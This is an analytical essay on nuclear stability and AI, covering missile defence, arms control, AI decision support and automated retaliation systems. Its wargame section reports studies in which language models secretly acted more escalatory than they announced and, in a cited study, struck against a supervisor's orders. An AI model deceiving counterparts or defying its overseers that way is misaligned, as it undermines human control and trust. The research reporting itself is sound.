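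Defence could also give leaders more time to decide. A leader who trusted a defence to stop eight missiles could wait during an alarm like the one in 1983, which showed five. Such a defence would not help with an alarm as large as the one in 1979, but it would make small attacks and accidental launches less dangerous. Large arsenals would remain credible, since losing eight warheads would barely weaken a full Russian attack.

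A missile defence can lower Ellsberg's threshold for the side that has it and raise the threshold for its rival. With the earlier values of −80 for striking first and −100 for suffering a first strike, the threshold was 80 per cent for each side. A small defence might halve its owner's loss from a weakened retaliation, from 80 to 40, but reduce the loss from a full attack only from 100 to 98. The owner's threshold would then fall to 41 per cent. If the defence also protected the leaders who would order retaliation, the rival's loss from striking first might rise from 80 to 95, which would raise its threshold to 95 per cent. The rival would then have less reason to strike first, even though it had more reason to fear an attack.

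The threat to a rival therefore depends a good deal on what the defence protects. Interceptors around Washington, command posts and silo fields would mostly make retaliation more certain, as the ABM Treaty's two permitted sites did. Liang cites an Atlantic Council finding that Russia takes this approach, concentrating its missile defence on leaders, command posts and nuclear forces. Interceptors in orbit protect everything below, including the cities that a weakened rival would threaten, so they give the rival more reason for alarm. The first stage of Golden Dome, which connects existing systems, should cause less concern in this respect than the space-based interceptors that might follow.

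### What rivals have done, and why

Most new Russian and Chinese weapons came before Golden Dome, and not all of them are responses to American missile defence. The table groups the main developments by likely cause.

| Development | Date | Link to American missile defence | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's Burevestnik cruise missile and Poseidon torpedo | Unveiled in 2018 | Strong: Putin presented them as a way past it | General modernisation of Russian forces |
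| China's nuclear arsenal triples | Since 2020 | Partial: more warheads help to overcome a defence | Fear of American counterforce and a wish for greater power |
| China tests a weapon that travels partly in orbit | 2021 | Plausible: it can approach from unexpected directions | Unclear |
| Russia suspends New START | February 2023 | None stated | American support for Ukraine |
| New START expires | February 2026 | Weak | Dispute over including China |
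| China and Russia condemn Golden Dome jointly | May 2025 and May 2026 | Direct | Wider rivalry with the United States |

Russia's new delivery systems are the clearest response to missile defence. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a supposedly unlimited range, so it could fly around radars and interceptors. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, which missile defences cannot intercept. It takes many hours to cross an ocean, so it is poorly suited to destroying missiles in silos and should make retaliation more certain without adding much to a first strike. Developing these weapons is also dangerous, and Brown notes that a failed Burevestnik test in 2019 reportedly killed five engineers.

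China's build-up is harder to explain. Wang and MacKenzie expect Chinese leaders to see Golden Dome as proof that they were right to expand, so Golden Dome did not cause the expansion but may make it harder to stop. They expect both countries to put more effort into existing programmes, such as hypersonic weapons and orbital delivery, rather than start new ones. If they are right, Golden Dome's effect will be difficult to measure, because it will consist of larger orders for systems already in production.

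New START ended mainly for other reasons. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). China refused, and its foreign ministry spokesman said Chinese and American nuclear forces were "not on the same level at all" (WHEE, *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*). American officials also objected that the treaty left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons.

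The treaty's end still affects the calculation, because neither side now has to keep N below a ceiling. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal agreement to do nothing drastic for six months during talks. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported that in late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday".

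On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to begin a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting weapons. The Arms Control Association noticed a possible change in China's position, because Xi's remarks published before the meeting left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control talks. But Trump said that China had asked for an American cut of 2,000 weapons, so China may still be making the demand in private.

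### Acting on fear before the capability exists

New silos and submarines take years to build, so a state that waits for proof that its rival can disarm it may start too late. Wang and MacKenzie note that Russia might adjust its forces before it knows what Golden Dome will look like, as it did after earlier American programmes.

Adopting launch on warning to guard against a disarming strike could create as much risk as the strike itself. Suppose leaders think a rival's programme has a 5 per cent chance of producing a disarming capability within ten years, and that the rival would then have a 20 per cent chance of using it. The chance of attack is then 1 per cent. If launch on warning carried a one in 1,000 chance of accidental war each year, it would create about the same risk over those ten years. The accident risk would also start at once, even though the rival might never gain the capability.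 Leaders may still choose launch on warning, because they can picture an enemy attack more easily than a fault in their own system.

Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states that trust their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear systems. By that reasoning, a government that fears future sensors and interceptors might automate its own warning or delegate authority to launch, even if they never work as claimed. Pimpale adds that a lagging state might try to sabotage its rival's AI development, in the extreme case by attacking data centres, and would have to act before the gap became too large to close.

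This does not make a nuclear war over a future capability likely. Swope and Dalton find it hard to imagine Russia or China launching a massive strike because the United States had decided to build a shield, and with good reason, since a preventive strike brings certain retaliation now to avoid a possible attack later. The more realistic danger is a false alarm or a crisis after both sides have spent years shortening decision times, enlarging their arsenals and making more hostile plans.

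A treaty could address part of this, because satellites can count silos and inspectors could count interceptors and their launchers. Pimpale doubts that a state with a large AI lead would agree to limits that mainly helped its rival, though the United States accepted the ABM Treaty when it was in some ways ahead in technology. Software is harder to verify, since a program that finds missile trucks in old satellite images leaves inspectors nothing to count. Lalwani recommends that governments keep crisis channels open and avoid describing advanced AI as a wonder weapon that they must be first to build. A rival's planners have little way of checking such claims and may believe them.

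## How AI advice could shape a decision to use nuclear weapons

A leader deciding whether to order the use of nuclear weapons must rely on what officers and advisers report. AI could influence those reports at several points, even without the authority to fire.

### From the warning centre to the president

In Blair's timeline of a Russian missile attack, the American president has to decide by about minute 17. The table shows what AI could do at each step before then.

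| Step | Minutes after launch | What AI could do | Minutes left when the step ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning teams assess the launch | 1–4 | Summarise sensor readings and intelligence reports | 13 |
| Officers contact the president and advisers | 4–9 | Estimate the enemy's intentions | 8 |
| The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | Rank the possible responses | 7 |
| The president and advisers confer | 10–17 | Forecast how the enemy would react to each response | 0 |

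A language model could attempt all four tasks, but its output would be harder to check with each one. An officer can compare a summary with the original reports, but nobody can check a forecast of how the Russian government would react to a nuclear strike, especially in seven minutes. Yet short deadlines may also make people rely on AI more, according to Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton University, in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*.

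Leaders would often have longer to decide. A government losing a conventional war might spend days considering whether to use a few nuclear weapons, and its staff could consult AI throughout. The extra time matters because leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its first days, and officials later dropped them.

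### How advice can narrow a human choice

Whoever draws up a president's list of options controls what the president can pick, even though the president still makes the decision. Military planners already prepare such lists, so AI could take over part of that work without changing who gives the order.

AI could also supply every number in Ellsberg's calculation. In his first example, the calculation favours striking first only if the chance of an enemy attack is above 80 per cent. If one program estimated that chance at 70 per cent, the president would have a reason to wait. Suppose another program then forecast that the enemy's retaliation would be weaker than planners had assumed, reducing the loss from striking first from 80 to 60. The threshold would fall to 60 per cent, and the same 70 per cent estimate would favour a strike. The president would still give the order, but would be relying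 on two forecasts that nobody can test.

A list of options can also leave out the best one. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In the 76 scenarios about crises, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. They could not recommend consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises. Across all topics, the alternatives they proposed mostly combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. In a real crisis, such a condition could make a settlement possible.

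The advice may also vary by chance. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, some of the five answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use and others recommended something non-nuclear. Staff who asked only once would not know that asking again might have reversed the advice.

AI advice about an enemy's intentions may also assume that leaders are more rational than they are. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from George Mason University, describes an AI system that played Russia in a wargame about defending the Arctic. The system behaved highly rationally and sometimes gave too little weight to leaders' psychology and political volatility. A president who relied on such a system might expect a frightened or humiliated opponent to calculate calmly.

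### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

Keeping a person in charge offers little protection if that person usually agrees with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who monitored a simulated flight without help with people who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Horowitz reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the people without the aid did better. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when that advice contradicted their training and other indicators that were completely accurate.

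Warning crews could fail in the same two ways, by missing an attack because the software did not flag it or by passing on a false alarm because it did. Such errors could cancel out the benefit of better software. Suppose an old warning system produces 100 false alarms over some period and crews catch 99 of them, so one reaches the president. A new system produces only ten over the same period, but crews trust it more and catch only eight, so two reach the president.

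The size of the effect probably depends on who is using the software. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, and Horowitz concludes that greater knowledge and experience can reduce the bias. A head of government could easily know only a little about AI. Warning officers should know more, but neither experiment tested trained crews who believed that a nuclear attack might be under way.

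Horowitz suggests that trust in a new technology tends to pass through three stages, each with its own nuclear risk.

| Stage | How much people trust the technology | Nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | More than it deserves | Crews accept a false warning, or leaders take chances because they overrate AI surveillance |
| Trust gap | Less than it deserves | Officers ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm |
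| Calibration | About as much as it deserves | Both kinds of mistake become less likely |

He considers the automation bias stage the most dangerous. His example of overtrust is the American Patriot air defence system, which misidentified friendly aircraft in 2003, with fatal results. For the trust gap, he cites Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better designs were available. He adds that a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning, because officers who slightly doubt good software are more likely to notice when it fails.

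Trust in AI advice about nuclear war may never become well calibrated. People learn how far to trust a navigation app because they find out when it sends them the wrong way, but no leader gets that kind of feedback on nuclear advice. An officer who has learned how one language model behaves may also find that its replacement behaves differently. Officers could learn how much to rely on a model for routine work, such as summarising reports, and still be guessing how much to rely on its forecasts of nuclear escalation.

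### When language models played nuclear rivals

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

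Each turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, including how far it could believe its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then privately chose its real action from 30 options. These ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.
4. The game revealed both actions at once, and territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory one.
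5. Any action that involved nuclear weapons, even a threat, carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushed it one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

A side won outright if it got five points ahead on territory. Otherwise, the side that was ahead when time ran out won. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

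| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached the level of threatening cities | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14%, both by accident | 7% |
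| Actions that matched what it had announced | 72% | 75% | 50% |

In 95 per cent of games, at least one model chose an option at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. This widely reported figure may overstate how often the models carried out a strike, because two of the options above that level are threats to attack cities. All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme option that an accident then escalated to all-out war.

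None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear threat or strike.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games without a deadline and games with one. It reached the level of nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every game against the other models without a deadline, but won three quarters of its games with one. It won one game with a limited nuclear strike on the last turn, after writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". However, Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without a deadline, and some of the deadline games also had higher stakes, such as the overthrow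 of the government. The results therefore cannot show how much of the change the deadline caused.

The models often did not do what they had announced. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels 60 to 70 per cent of its actions went further than announced. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. GPT-5.2 usually did what it had announced or something milder, and its opponents came to expect restraint. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes on the nineteenth, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had built its reputation for restraint deliberately.

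The models' predictions are the results most relevant to estimating an enemy's intentions. Between 51 and 66 per cent of them were close to what the opponent did, but 6 to 11 per cent seriously underestimated the opponent's action. On the turn when GPT-5.2 abandoned its restraint, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it threatened. A president would most need a forecast when an opponent is about to change course, and forecasts that rely on past behaviour are least useful at that point.

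### How far the rules explain the escalation

Payne's rules gave the models reasons to escalate. Territory went to whichever side acted more aggressively, so conceding usually meant losing ground. Threats against cities counted fully towards territory only after one side had used nuclear weapons. An all-out attack led to mutual destruction only if both sides ordered one on the same turn, whereas a real attacker would have to fear retaliation from any surviving forces. In one scenario, the models were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", the situation that second-strike capability is meant to prevent. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) also criticised the scenarios as too extreme to support conclusions about the real world.

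A smaller experiment suggests that the goal a model receives could be decisive. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with a border dispute and let them set their own aims. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the players describe their moves freely, while Payne's models chose from a list, so they cannot say which difference between the two experiments mattered.

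Another possible cause is the text that models learn from. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that this text contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. Neither the rules nor the training text fully accounts for Payne's results, because models that played under the same rules behaved very differently. GPT-5.2 kept losing games that a more aggressive strategy might have won, so something other than the scoring must have caused its restraint.

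### Earlier and later tests

The earlier experiments used much weaker models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In its simulations, copies of one model played eight countries over 14 days, choosing from 27 actions (*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five models escalated at first and tended to start arms races, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar problems in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

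Results from 2026 vary greatly with the design of the test. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the problem to a single move. The model was told to win while advising the only country with nuclear weapons, against an enemy that could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues instead asked models to advise a real state and did not tell them to win. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the table can compare that model across all three experiments.

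| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long crisis against a nuclear rival | Reached that level in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Similar, often with higher stakes | Reached that level in 100% of games |
| Touchent | One move, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about advice to a real state | Under 2% of answers |

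Part of the gap arises because one study's rate is per game and the other's is per answer. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of games of that length. That is still well below the 64 to 86 per cent that Payne found, so the situation and instructions probably matter too. Even so, a low rate on single questions is less reassuring than it looks if staff consult a model throughout a long crisis.

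In Jensen and colleagues' study, each of the eight models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of its answers about crises and nuclear use in at most 2 per cent. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in policy. Sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and raised the idea of a nuclear strike had less effect than the country being advised, adding at most eight percentage points.

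Touchent found that the language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches nuclear weapons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a follow-up test, the prompt stayed in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. A government could not assume that a model whose advice seemed cautious in one test would still be cautious after its own engineers rewrote the instructions.

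None of these studies repeats Payne's games with newer models, and none includes the most capable models of late 2026. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes other, less violent AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most crises ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. The 95 per cent figure from Payne's games is therefore a poor estimate of what AI would advise in a real crisis.

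### Would a leader listen?

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to give AI the role it has in these experiments. Leaders are confident in their own judgement and would not blindly follow a machine on the most important decision of their lives. Voters would also object, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting language models make such decisions.

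This is a good argument against expecting a president to ask a chatbot whether to launch. It is a weaker argument against AI influencing the advice prepared for a leader, who might never learn that AI had written the summary or drawn up the options. Some officials already use language models in related work. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes wargames in which language models assist intelligence officers or play allies and adversaries. The games let officers test AI at low risk, but the officers may carry habits from them into other work.

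The simulations also leave out the staff who would handle a model's advice before it reached a president. Officers might reject a reckless recommendation, or automation bias might lead them to pass it on. Simulations in which models play only against each other cannot show which is more likely. A more direct test would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without AI advice and compare their decisions. *Play to prevent* (European Leadership Network, 2025) proposes experimental wargames to study how decision-support AI might change nuclear crises.

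### AI in the 2026 Iran war

The war with Iran shows how armed forces already use AI under pressure, though not for nuclear decisions. According to AI Frontiers, American and Israeli forces tracked hundreds of thousands of moving objects and analysed them for possible targets. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, an average of one every four minutes. Iran used AI to help track and target tankers and American helicopters. AI Frontiers found no evidence linking AI to the decision to go to war.

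At that pace, officers may have had little time to check each recommendation, but the number of strikes alone does not show how carefully they checked. The strike on the school in Minab, described earlier, would be evidence of automation bias only if software had selected the building and officers had accepted its advice despite signs that it was wrong. American forces used AI in the same war, but that does not establish either condition.

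Nuclear planners need this kind of help less because, as AI Frontiers notes, their targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. The war could still affect nuclear decisions by changing how much officers trust AI. Officers who use AI to find missile launchers can often learn within hours whether it was right. If it usually was, they may trust similar software to estimate whether a rival is about to launch a nuclear attack, even though they have no such record for those estimates.

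### The case that AI advice would help

Some analysts think AI could make a nuclear decision safer. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, suggests that AI could help to "understand escalation pathways", as long as people decide whether to use the weapons. Horowitz describes the argument that AI would give leaders more time to think. It would add only about three minutes in missile warning, but might save more time in a crisis that lasts for days, when it could read thousands of reports that advisers would otherwise skim or miss.

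AI could also expose doubtful reports. In an alarm like the one in June 1980, software could show within seconds that command posts were receiving different missile counts, and tell the president which sensors had detected nothing. It is less clear whether a language model would question an alarm whose data were consistent, as Petrov did in 1983. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says it is "anyone's guess" what an AI system would have concluded that night.

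There is some evidence that models can find ways out of a crisis. League and Dawson's players did so twice when nobody had told them to win. When Jensen and colleagues let models propose their own answers, 12 of the 40 proposals differed clearly from the model's usual choice, eight towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. These samples are small. Still, suggesting a compromise is one of the safer things AI could do, because leaders can ignore a bad suggestion and lose little.

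In Payne's games, some AI models handled doubtful intelligence better than others. In the scenario that warned of an imminent nuclear attack, Claude wrote that the intelligence had "significant gaps" and began by returning its forces to their original positions, though it later escalated and won. In another game with the same scenario, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn.

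## Automated retaliation and why a state might want it

If an attack kills everyone with the authority to order retaliation, c, the share of surviving warheads whose crews receive the order, falls to zero. In the earlier example, a state with 400 warheads could still deliver about 97 after absorbing an attack. A 50 per cent chance of losing all its leaders before they could order retaliation would cut the average to about 49, but the actual result would be either about 97 or none, and an attacker might strike in the hope that it would be none.

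Automation could let retaliation go ahead without the leaders, so an attacker could not rely on preventing it by attacking them. It might also make leaders less likely to strike first, or to launch on a doubtful warning, if they were sure that retaliation would follow in any case. In 1993 Viktor Surikov, who had spent 30 years working on Soviet missiles, told an American interviewer that the Soviet posture had basically been to strike first in a crisis. He said well-informed leaders did not believe that their communications, launchers and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon.

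### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union built a system for this purpose called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, warns that officials have released almost nothing about it and that most of what outsiders know is rumour. Still, most accounts describe a similar sequence:

1. Leaders who fear an attack switch the system on.
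2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as tremors, flashes, radiation and sudden changes in air pressure.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks its links to the General Staff, the top military command. If the links work and no further signs of attack appear for a while, it shuts down. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* puts the wait at between 15 minutes and an hour.
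4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. If the people in the bunker decide to fire, they launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters. In flight, these rockets broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles in silos and submarines.

The last step apparently worked in a test in November 1984. According to Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*, a command rocket in flight sent the order to a heavy missile at Baikonur, which took off and hit its target area in Kamchatka.

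Perimeter raises c but not s, because it does not protect missiles in their silos. It also requires signs of nuclear explosions, so a false alarm like the one in 1983 could not set it off. Several things would have to go wrong together to trigger it by mistake, but this could happen in a war. Heavy conventional bombing of command posts could shake the ground and cut the links to the General Staff when frightened leaders had already switched the system on. A RAND study treats a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

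### How much of it is automatic

Surikov told Hines that he and his staff had designed a trigger that would launch the command rockets automatically if the sensors detected an attack and the leaders were dead or out of contact. His superiors approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, probably while he was chief of the General Staff, rejected it on a trusted general's advice. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

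This fits the accounts in which officers in a bunker make the final decision. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says three were on duty when the system began operating in 1985. RAND, by contrast, calls Perimeter an automated system that allows a launch without oversight from national leaders, though that description could also cover a launch by junior officers. The word "automated" may explain some of the disagreement, since machines appear to have handled sensing and delivered orders while people decided whether to launch. Surikov's account is the best evidence for this because he worked on the design, but it rests on one interviewer's notes and cannot rule out later changes.

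Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that experts also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. Military Review reports that Russia took it off duty in June 1995. But according to Ryabikhin, the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still on duty. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* cites a Russian news agency's report that it has since been upgraded. Ryabikhin also mentions an unconfirmed claim that its central component runs on AI software. He does not say what the software would do, and "AI" in a system from the 1980s could mean rule-based automation.

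### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, proposed that the United States consider an automated system of its own. They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were shrinking the time available to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They saw three other ways out:

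- build forces that could absorb a surprise attack, for instance by putting missiles on trucks and trains;
- adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent;
- place American missiles close to rivals, so that they face the same danger and agree to arms control.

Under their fourth option, the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, select the matching response and order it. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described this as giving AI control over the launch button. That is accurate for the moment of launch, though the president would already have decided which responses the AI could select.

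Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin described their proposal in more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During an attack, the system in manual mode would remind the president of the response chosen for the most similar scenario. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the enemy. The system would then respond to an attack by itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

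O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new Russian weapons had not changed the balance. Over a long route, a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more time. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are dangerous, but they have been for decades. O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with the information available in a war, when the enemy would feed false data to sensors and destroy communications. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, but Go players can always see every piece.

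O'Brien is right about the gliders. The short-range threat is more serious, but automation is a poor answer to it. If a stealthy cruise missile escapes detection, as Blair expects, deciding faster does not help, because the software has no warning to act on. A system like Perimeter would at least register the attack once the warheads exploded. If the sensors do detect the missile, a machine could save some silo missiles and bombers by launching them in time. American submarines at sea would survive anyway, and their crews can wait hours for an order.

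Automatic mode would also bring back the false alarms that Perimeter avoids, because it would act on warning of an attack. If a president left it on during a ten-day crisis, the chance of an accidental nuclear launch would be about one in 1,000 with a single sensor, using the earlier figure of one false alarm in 10,000 days. The chance would be about one in 10,000 with two sensors that share fusion software, and one in 10 million with two fully independent sensors. Using several algorithms would not provide that independence if they all relied on the same false data.

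Requiring a person to step in when the algorithms disagree is a sensible safeguard against error, but the system exists for cases in which that person may be dead. An attacker who could confuse one algorithm and kill the president might prevent the automatic response altogether.

The rehearsals are the most useful part of the plan. Lowther and McGiffin say presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would be learning on the job during an attack. A president could practise, and record preferred responses, without giving a machine the power to carry them out.

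### Automation as a threat

Perimeter and the American proposal are both meant to deter a nuclear attack. A state could also use automation to get its way in a smaller conflict. A threat of nuclear war over a limited gain is hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A machine would not take that into account unless it were programmed to. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the situation to two drivers speeding towards each other, where the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

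Three survey experiments in Britain tested this idea. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that President Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read versions in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored this warning. In one version, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed that Russia had switched this system on.

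In the first two experiments, each member of the public read one of the two nuclear threats. The second experiment used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. In the third, members of parliament (MPs) read both threats in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the threat that Putin controlled.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
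|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher: 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% | No statistically significant difference | Higher: support for crossing it was about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not statistically significant |

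In the first experiment, replacing the vague warning with an explicit nuclear threat also raised the share of the public who thought nuclear use likely if NATO crossed the line from 35 to 56 per cent, and reduced support for crossing it from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats had drawbacks for Russia, since they made people more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not significantly add to those drawbacks.

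Oddly, the MPs found the automated threat no more believable than the ordinary one but were more willing to give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that an automated system would make backing down easier to explain to voters. The effect is also small in absolute terms, since nine per cent of 117 is about ten people.

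The accident figures suggest a limit to automated threats. A threat works by making it safer to comply than to resist. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about the same amount whether or not NATO crossed the line, so complying seemed to add no more safety than it did without automation. People may still have backed away because the situation seemed more dangerous overall. But a government that expects the system to misfire even if it complies might attack the system instead, an option the experiments did not examine.

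### What the surveys can show about leaders

The experiments are good evidence that the wording of a threat can change opinions, because the version people read, or the order in which they read the versions, was random. They are weaker evidence of how a prime minister would respond in a real crisis. The MPs answered a questionnaire with no lives at stake, and without secret briefings or consultation with allies. Few would have a direct say in such a decision, and leaders in Poland or the United States might react differently.

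The respondents also knew that the automated system was real. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that a government would struggle to prove this to an enemy, because it could not share the software without exposing weaknesses and would have good reason to bluff. They think a threat could work even if the enemy did not fully believe it, but they did not vary how certain respondents were, so the experiments do not show how much doubt would spoil the effect.

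The surveys' main limitation is that they asked people on the receiving end of the threat, so they cannot show whether a leader would hand a launch decision to a machine to make it. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to do so. The Soviet case supports their view. Moscow kept Perimeter secret for years, and a secret system cannot frighten an enemy who doesn't know about it, so its main use must have been to assure retaliation, and perhaps to reassure Soviet leaders.

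### Do vulnerable states automate more?

Horowitz argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate take fewer risks with AI. Such states gain little from a machine that fires faster, but a state that expects to lose its leaders or missiles in the first minutes of an attack may accept the risk of a malfunction. The table compares this prediction with what five states have done.

| State | How secure its retaliation looks | Steps towards automation | Fit with the thesis |
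|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very: submarines in the open ocean | Automated delivery of orders, after a person starts it | Good |
| Russia | Large and varied force, but little warning time | Perimeter, automated warning levels, Poseidon | Partial |
| China | Less: few warheads on launchers, submarines easier to find | No known automation of the launch decision | Poor so far |
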